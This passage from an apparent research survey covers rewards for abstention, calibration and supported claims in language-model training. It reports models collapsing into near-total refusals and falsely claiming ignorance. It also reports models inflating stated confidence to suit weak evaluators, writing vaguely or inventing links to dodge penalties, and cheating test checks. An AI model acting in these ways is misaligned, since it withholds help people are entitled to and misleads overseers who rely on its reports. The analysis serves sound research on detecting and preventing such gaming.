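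Amatya and colleagues struggled to reproduce this balance. In four of their five runs, the model declined 97% to 100% of questions in the last fifth of training. Those runs either used the higher learning rate in the released code or skipped a preliminary stage in which the model imitates prepared answers. The fifth run included that stage and used the lower learning rate given in the paper, and its model declined only 0.2% of questions. The preliminary stage may partly explain the difference, since in one test it cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% before GRPO began, which left few for GRPO to reinforce.

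They saw the same problem with FAITH, a method that rewards a model for declining questions it probably can't answer. FAITH's own estimator classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in four tests as unknown to the model, yet the retrained model almost never declined. It had first learnt to imitate short correct answers, so it produced few refusals for the reward to reinforce.

Amatya and colleagues also tested the trained model that Ren and colleagues had released. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

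| Result on 500 SimpleQA questions | Original model | Released KnowRL model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Right | 9 | 2 |
| Right answers as a share of attempts | 2.0% | 5.7% |

Ren and colleagues' protocol measures accuracy as in the last row, leaving refusals out of the denominator. Accuracy measured this way nearly triples, although the number of right answers falls from nine to two. With only two right answers in 35 attempts, chance could easily explain the higher rate. The released model is still far better for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one. But with a penalty of 3 for each error, it would score −97 in total, while a program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0.

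### Questions with no answer

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, avoided rewarding every refusal by training on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. One of their unanswerable examples is to find the value of *x*² + *y* when *y* is not defined. About 30% of the questions were unanswerable, and the researchers knew in advance which ones.

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
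|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

Every response could also earn a reward of 1 for following the required format. A small language model judged whether the explanation of what was missing matched a reference. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate examples of good answers and refusals.

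The next table shows results on a test of about 2,900 questions built for the project. It includes results for versions of the reward with a smaller penalty for declining answerable questions.

| Version of the model | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| After imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Full training, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
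| Full training, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Full training, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The final model, with the penalty of 1, declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of them, compared with 0.6% originally. On two tests not used in training, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. This is a better balance than in the collapsed KnowRL runs. However, the model trained without unanswerable questions got about ten percentage points more of the answerable ones right. Most of the increase in refusals on the main test also came from imitation, before any reward for abstaining was applied.

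This reward teaches a model to recognise defective questions rather than its own ignorance. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a wrong guess earns 0 and an honest "I don't know" earns −1. One such question is when Ilse Varnhorn's premiere took place, because a surviving concert programme could settle it. A model confident that the question had an answer would score higher by inventing a date than by admitting that it didn't know.

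### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can also let the model answer and reward it for accurately stating how likely its answer is to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, a method that combines a reward for correctness with a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected score is highest when the stated probability is accurate. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer.

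One common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting this score from a reward of 1 for correctness gives 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is 2*pc* − *c*², which is highest at *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

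*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects such rewards to the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*). If a model is asked the same question once for each possible threshold *t*, stating 60% confidence amounts to answering at every threshold below 60% and declining at the rest. The paper proves that any sum of the resulting scores with positive weights is a reward that favours both accuracy and honest confidence. The Brier reward above is one of these sums.

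The balance between the two parts matters. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions about supplied documents, after removing two random documents from each set. The table shows its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
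| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model earns the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. If twice the Brier score is subtracted from a reward for correctness, the best honest attempt has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when the chance of being right is below 50%, so the model earns more by giving up and stating a confidence of 0. The models sometimes did this by answering "Unknown", which amounts to abstaining, though Tan and colleagues count it as a wrong answer. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy with the doubled score fell to practically zero at every level of difficulty, although the model trained on correctness alone solved 53% of the easy ones. The KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals in a similar way.

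Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's mistakes can affect the model's stated confidence. The formulas show how large the effect could be. If the evaluator catches errors at rate *d* and accepts everything else, the model earns the highest reward by stating the chance that its answer will be accepted, 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*, rather than the chance that it is right. If the evaluator catches one error in ten, the model does best to state 93% confidence in an answer that has a 30% chance of being right. In the earlier illustration, the model would state 95% confidence in the obscure claim, which is true 50% of the time, and 82% in the familiar one, which is true 80% of the time. A reader who relied on the stated figures would therefore trust the obscure claim more.

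### Whether the model really doesn't know

"I don't know" is a claim that an evaluator may be unable to check. KnowRL gives a reward of 1 for any refusal, even when the model could have answered. A model can therefore earn the reward by falsely claiming ignorance, as the collapsed arithmetic models did when they declined problems they had reliably solved before training. Such refusals count as substitution if they replace answers the evaluator could have checked. The harm is different because the reader loses information but doesn't form a false belief about the subject.

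The published refusal rates don't show how often this happens. The final *Abstain-R1* model declined 20.4% of answerable questions, but that figure includes both questions it couldn't answer and any it could. To separate them, researchers could make the model answer each declined question several times and mark the answers. If it was right 90% of the time on questions it had declined at a stated threshold of 75%, most of those refusals would be unwarranted. Kalai and colleagues suggest a broader audit that compares accuracy and error rates across thresholds. But both methods require the right answers, so neither works on questions the evaluator can't settle.

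Agreement among repeated answers can partly check a model's answers without a reference answer. FAITH uses this agreement to estimate a model's knowledge. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, the model was right more than twice as often on questions classified as known as on the others. However, a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

None of these experiments tested abstention on questions that the training evaluator couldn't settle. Ren and colleagues had reference answers, Liang, Zhai and Kang had labels for every question, and Tan and colleagues assumed that each question had a well-defined set of correct answers. Tan and colleagues removed documents, which made the questions harder for the model but left the evaluator fully informed, whereas drift concerns cases where the evaluator lacks information. The reward model that Kang and colleagues trained without a search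 engine was a weaker evaluator, but they measured how many false facts the language model stated, not how often it abstained.

Researchers could run the missing test with ordinary factual questions whose answers they already have. The evaluator would catch only one error in ten on a randomly chosen half of the topics, and every error on the rest. With a penalty of 3, the calculation above predicts that the model will keep declining uncertain questions on the well-checked topics and stop declining them on the others. If it kept declining on both, the caution it had learnt on the well-checked topics would have carried over to the others.

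## Penalties for unsupported claims and better checking

A long answer contains many claims, so a model can leave out one it has low confidence in and still answer the question. A developer can encourage this by penalizing the model for every claim it makes and rewarding only those that a checker supports. The penalty discourages obscure made-up claims, but also true claims the checker can't confirm. The alternative is to make more claims checkable.

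### A charge for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, describe a training method called CURE. The model reasons about a question, then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The main reward for an answer with *n* claims is

*R* = (*z*₁ − 0.6) + … + (*z*ₙ − 0.6),

where *z* is 1 if the checker finds support for the claim and 0 otherwise. A supported claim earns 0.4 and an unsupported one costs 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if its chance of support is above 60%. The ratio of cost to gain, 1.5, is the same as the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) for a 60% threshold in the scoring of abstention.

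Because the reward is a sum, it favours correcting unsupported claims over deleting them more strongly than the precision-based reward of Chen and colleagues does. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 2.0. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises the score to 3.2, and correcting them raises it to 4.0.

An answer must also pass three tests, or it receives −1 whatever its claims would have earned:

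- **Relevance.** A language model acting as judge writes its own answer and must prefer the trained model's.
- **Verifiability.** The judge must consider more than 70% of the claims specific, objective and factual.
- **Faithfulness.** More than 70% of the listed claims must match the model's reasoning.

Training has four stages. The model first imitates prepared examples, then learns to pass the three tests, then learns to state accurate confidences, and finally trains with the main reward. At the end, another prompt turns the claims with a confidence of at least 0.8 into the final answer. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

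| Version | Claims supported, general questions | Claims supported, biographies | Calibration error, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.5% | 45.7% | 12.4 points |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 79.4% | 47.1% | Not available |
| CURE after imitation | 85.1% | 51.5% | 36.1 points |
| After learning the three tests | 83.7% | 49.2% | 43.8 points |
| After learning confidence | 89.8% | 64.7% | 19.5 points |
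| After the main reward | 90.2% | 65.9% | 18.9 points |

The penalty itself seems to have contributed little, since the last stage added 0.4 percentage points on general questions and 1.2 on biographies. Most of the gain on biographies came from the confidence stage, which trained the model on pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences. That training mainly teaches a model which of its claims should get low confidence. Since the final answer omits claims with confidence below 0.8, the improvement probably came largely from leaving claims out.

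The comparison with the earlier reward is also doubtful. Liu and Wang took the 47.1% from Chen and colleagues, who reported a gain of 21.2 points on biographies. That gain implies a starting accuracy of about 26% rather than 45.7%. The two projects evidently measured accuracy differently, so 47.1% and 65.9% are not directly comparable.

On biographies, the final model's confidences were no better than the original's. Its calibration error was higher, and it gave a supported claim higher confidence than an unsupported one 68% of the time, compared with 69% for the original. On general questions, this figure rose from 59% for the original to 67% for the final model.

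Liu and Wang measured coverage against prepared lists of facts and describe it as competitive with the original model's, but they show the comparison only in a chart. Coverage fell when they raised the penalty from 0.6 to 1.0. At 1.0, a supported claim scores 0 and an unsupported one scores -1, so making claims can't increase the model's reward.

### What the verifiability test catches

CURE's verifiability test counts vague claims, which VeriScore leaves out of its score, and too many of them can make the whole answer fail. But the judge looks only at a claim's wording and has instructions to ignore outside evidence. It would probably reject the claims about Ilse Varnhorn's influence on "many later composers" and the performances by 2040. It would accept the claims about the premiere in Riga and the canon in her quartet, because both are specific. The test therefore catches vague claims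 and open-ended predictions, but only the search for evidence discourages claims about obscure facts.

The test has gaps even for vague claims. In an answer with ten claims, two can fail it without penalty, and each earns 0.4 if the search happens to support it. Under the judge's instructions, predictions that state a condition also pass. One example given of a verifiable claim is that the price of gold could drop if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but no future price could refute a claim that it "could" drop.

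An answer that fails the test can receive a higher reward than one that passes. Suppose an answer lists 20 claims and the checker supports half of them. Its reward is −2, while an answer with 20 vague claims fails the test and receives −1. A short answer with a few safe claims would receive more than either. Liu and Wang do not report that their model exploited the smaller penalty for vague answers.

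Their experiments with CURE do not isolate the effect of the verifiability test. They added the three test scores together in the second stage and required all three in the last, and never trained a model with only the verifiability test removed. Verifiability rose in the second stage, but they measured it with the same judge model that had supplied the reward. They tested CURE for accuracy and calibration, but not for drift.

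One of their own demonstrations, used to produce the answers that the model first imitates, contains a small case of substitution. The claim that the hand stencils in Pech Merle, a French cave, are the oldest known has a confidence of only 0.6, so the demonstration calls them "famous" instead. A single older stencil would refute "oldest", whereas "famous" is hardly refutable. Another demonstration replaces "two" people killed with "several", which is less precise but still checkable. Nobody has counted how often the trained model makes either kind of change.

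### Full penalty and partial credit

CURE treats a claim without evidence like a refuted one. Some scoring systems for long reports are more lenient. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explores document collections and writes reports with citations. Its evaluation gives a supported claim 1, a partly supported one 0.5, one without a citation 0.3, one whose cited source cannot be retrieved 0.25, and an unsupported one 0. Claims with missing or inaccessible sources get some credit because neither problem contradicts the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, gives 0 to both unverifiable and hallucinated claims. Both scoring systems grade finished reports, and neither is used as a training reward.

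To see what partial credit would do in training, suppose that Varnhorn's quartet really premiered in Riga, but the only evidence is a concert programme in an archive with nothing online. The table applies CURE's penalty of 0.6, first with no credit for claims the search finds nothing about, and then with a credit of 0.25.

| Claim | Truth | Result of the search | Full penalty | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
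| She came from Bremen | True | Supports it | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| The premiere was in Riga | True | Finds nothing | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| The premiere was in Oslo | False | Finds nothing | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| She came from Hamburg | False | Contradicts it | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The full penalty is the same for the true premiere, the invented one, and a claim that the encyclopedia contradicts. Partial credit distinguishes refuted claims from unsettled ones, but it still treats the true and invented premieres alike. At a credit of 0.25, stating either premiere lowers the model's reward. The credit would have to exceed 0.6 for stating the true premiere to raise its reward, and stating the invented one would then raise it too.

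A graded scale can also create its own incentives. Under the scores for claims in *Nomad*, removing a citation earns 0.3, while a citation that fails to support the claim earns 0. If we ignore partial support, a model therefore scores best by citing a source only when the chance that it supports the claim is above 30%. Jia and colleagues score numbers separately, and there the order is reversed. A number without a citation earns 0, but one whose citation leads to a page that can't be retrieved earns 0.1, even if the link is invented. A model trained on that score would do better to invent a link than to give none.

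The full penalty has worked against drift in one test, though only on an artificial task. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded their logic models only for valid certificates, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout. This worked because either verdict in a logic puzzle can have a certificate. In the code task, the same rule would never reward the answer "correct" and would push the model toward calling every program buggy. It would also never reward stating true facts that have no accessible source.

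### Rare facts, predictions and hedges

Such facts may make up a large share of the claims that the penalty discourages. Nobody knows how many of the 135 undecided claims in the test by Song and colleagues were true. A model trained on the full penalty loses the same amount for each undecided claim, true or false, so the training discourages it from repeating anything it learnt from a source that the checker can't reach.

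CURE's verifiability test creates a different problem for predictions. If someone asks whether orchestras will rediscover Varnhorn, a useful answer might compare her with other forgotten composers and give a probability. The test would reject a plain forecast but could accept one that begins "If a major label records her quartets". The model could therefore pass the test by adding conditions that don't make its forecasts more informative.

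Hedging is harder to score because a doubtful claim can be valuable if its doubt is accurate. A historian might welcome "probably Riga, though I can't confirm it" as a lead. CURE's main reward ignores the stated confidence, so the penalty for an unsupported claim is 0.6 whether the model states 30% or 99% confidence. Liu and Wang had tried adding a Brier score for each claim to the main reward, but about 95% of the stated confidences ended above 0.9, so they kept confidence separate. This prevents the inflation, but the model still has an incentive to drop a doubtful claim rather than label it honestly.

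### Finding more claims and requiring sources

Checkers can become better at finding the claims in a text. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for claim decomposition, rewarding it when the resulting claims were well formed and led a separate checker to the right verdict. The final verdicts had an average macro-F1 score of 71.75% across six tests, compared with 69.76% when a model of the same size was given VeriScore's instructions. Macro-F1 gives the supported and unsupported classes equal weight.

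This helps with sentences that nest several facts inside one another. But the new program also skips any sentence where it finds no verifiable claim, and any sentence too ambiguous to rewrite so it makes sense alone. Skipped sentences don't lower the score, so a model rewarded through this checker could still gain by writing vaguely. Magomere and colleagues measured the checker's accuracy but did not use it to train a model to write answers.

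Another approach is to have the model supply the evidence. GopherCite did this with quotations, as did WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021 that browsed the web before answering. Their raters could examine a passage instead of looking for one. This can make a long-tail fact checkable when a source exists but the rater would not have found it. If the Riga programme were online, for example, the model could cite it and earn a reward that it would not have received if the rater had relied on a ten-minute search.

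Current systems apply the same idea to long reports. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for assigning credit to the steps of research agents, has a citation verifier that works as follows:

1. It splits the claim into its important factual parts, keeping names, dates, numbers and qualifications.
2. It checks whether the supplied sources directly support each part. A paraphrase counts, but a passage on the same topic or a plausible inference does not.
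3. It gives a score of 0 if no part has direct support and 1 if only some of the content does. The highest score is 2.

The verifier isn't allowed to use outside knowledge, so a false claim passes if the cited page contains the same error. Dunn's claim about precognition would be as hard for the verifier to judge as for a human rater. *Deep FinResearch Bench* partly addresses this by separately scoring the websites a report cites, rating company filings as more trustworthy than social media.

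A citation requirement also needs a rule for claims without citations. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, gives a report with no legal citations the maximum trust score of 1.0 and relies on its other scores to account for missing citations. Rewarding a model on the trust score alone would favour citing nothing. *DREAM* (2026), another test of research reports, takes the harmonic mean of the share of verifiable claims that have citations and a measure of how faithfully the sources support them, so the result is low if either part is low. A report with ten verifiable claims scores 0.67 if it cites sources for five and all five hold up, or if it cites sources for all ten and only five hold up. It scores 0 if it cites nothing.

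Even this combination counts only verifiable claims, so vague generalities go unpenalized. It also can't help with a true fact that has no accessible source. These measures test the support for a report's citations but don't compare a model's claims before and after training, so they can't show whether a citation requirement reduces drift or moves it into uncited prose.

### Ratings after the consequences

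A person who can't check a claim may still find out later that it was false. Liang and colleagues therefore tried hindsight simulation in *RLHS*, in which the shopping assistant's simulated customer sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a television has the required screen, and the assistant can't tell from its information whether it does. Under the scoring described earlier, and ignoring the price, a customer who buys it on the assistant's assurance has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4. A customer who hears "I don't know" and buys nothing gets 0. The assurance probably earns the better rating right after the conversation, but the honest answer does better on average once the outcome is visible.

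Liang and colleagues report that across three consultancy tasks and experiments with people, this training made the assistants substantially more useful than training on immediate ratings, while satisfaction stayed high. This comparison is close to the matched runs that a test of drift needs, since it changes what the evaluator knows when giving the rating. But greater usefulness doesn't show that an assistant makes fewer uncheckable claims, because it could recommend better products while its descriptions stayed just as vague.

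Hindsight helps evaluators check a claim only when its truth affects something they will see. A false premiere date has no visible consequence for most people who read about Varnhorn. A simulated outcome is also only as good as the facts in the simulation. The shop simulation has a table of what each product can do, but there is no such table for advice about a career or an illness. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

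### Predictions with known outcomes

For predictions, the developer can ask the model for a probability and reward it according to its Brier score once the outcome is known. To avoid waiting, the developer can ask about events that have already happened but took place after the model's training text ends, as long as nothing in the question reveals the result.

GRPO needs care here because all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, two sampled answers give it 70% and 80%, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

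| | Answer of 70% | Answer of 80% | Advantage of the 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.025 |
| It doesn't happen | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.075 |

The average advantage of the 80% answer is 0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.075 = −0.005, so training correctly favours 70%. Standard GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards, which turns the two advantages into +1 and −1. The average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours 80%. By the same calculation, it would favour 90% over 80%, and so on up to certainty. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), which Bottman and Oblomkov cite, reports this kind of overconfidence with GRPO. Leaving out the division avoids the problem in this example.

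Training on known outcomes works only for predictions with a clear date and criterion. It can't settle the claim about 2040, or a claim that orchestras "could" take up Varnhorn's work. If the model chooses its own predictions and isn't penalized for unresolved ones, it can gain by choosing distant dates. The developer can prevent this by fixing the event and the date in the question. A test of forecasting accuracy would then show whether the probabilities improved, but not whether the model still included uncheckable predictions in its other answers.

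### Expert checks of a sample

Someone who can read the score can check the claim about the canon in Varnhorn's quartet without finding a new source or waiting for a later outcome. Experts are too slow to check every answer, but they could check a random sample and penalise the errors they find.

In the earlier illustration, obscure claims earned 0.26 more reward on average than familiar ones, and the ordinary evaluator missed errors in 45 of every 100 obscure claims and two of every 100 familiar ones. Suppose an expert checks a share *π* of all claims and finds every error in them, and that each error found earns −*F* instead of 1. The advantage of obscure claims disappears when *π*(1 + *F*) reaches 0.26/0.43, or about 0.60.

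The table gives the required share for three penalties. It also estimates the cost for 10,240 answers with one claim each, assuming a check takes ten minutes and an expert earns $100 an hour. These assumptions are illustrative, and a visit to an archive would cost far more.

| Penalty for an error the expert finds | Share of claims to check | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 512 | $51,200 |
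| 9 | 6% | 102 | $10,200 |
| 59 | 1% | 17 | $1,700 |

Rare checks with huge penalties take little expert time, but they may train the model badly. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied checks on a sample of answers to programming and arithmetic problems, using a stricter program in place of the expert. Their models had already learnt to cheat an easier check, for instance by supplying their own test function, and at the start they cheated in about a quarter of their answers.

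In the programming task, an answer that passed the easy check received a reward of 3.5, a well-formed failure received 0.5, and an answer caught cheating received −2.5. When a third of the passing answers were checked at random, cheating still earned an average reward of about 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5 = 1.52, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Late in training, 46% to 56% of answers involved cheating.

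A much larger penalty can correct that average. In the arithmetic task, the researchers checked a random 28% of passing answers and raised the penalty from −0.8 to −5.94 to compensate. Cheating fell, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with their best method. When they checked every passing answer, accuracy came within about two points of that method's, so they attribute the loss to the randomness of the occasional large penalties rather than to the stricter standard.

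Li and colleagues' best method was to check the groups with the fewest passing answers first. They did this because, under GRPO, a passing answer has a larger advantage when few others in its group pass. In a group of 16, its advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one that passes and 0.97 if half of them pass. In the programming task, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many checks as random selection.

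This is closer to a test against drift than most of the evidence on better checking, because the cheating answers were the ones the ordinary evaluator wrongly accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such checks matter. A flawed checker's feedback can fit several different rules for what counts as correct, so that feedback alone can't suppress exploits without also losing correct answers. Additional audits can suppress exploits without that loss if their correction is strong enough.

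It is less clear how the method would work with prose. In these experiments, a program settled every case it examined. A musicologist could settle the claim about the canon but not the one about 2040. A biography also has no single pass-or-fail result, so the developer would need another way to decide which claims an expert should check.

Experts can also test an automated checker without their judgments being used as a reward. For *DEER* (2025), a test of expert reports, two evaluators with a master's degree or equivalent experience in the subject independently judged 100 randomly chosen claims against their cited sources. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed, and their final verdicts were the standard for judging the automated checker. A developer could repeat this during training, with experts who look beyond the cited sources, and record how often the training evaluator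 accepted a false claim. Samples of 100 claims could reveal a rise in that rate from 10% to 25%, but would probably miss a rise from 10% to 13%.
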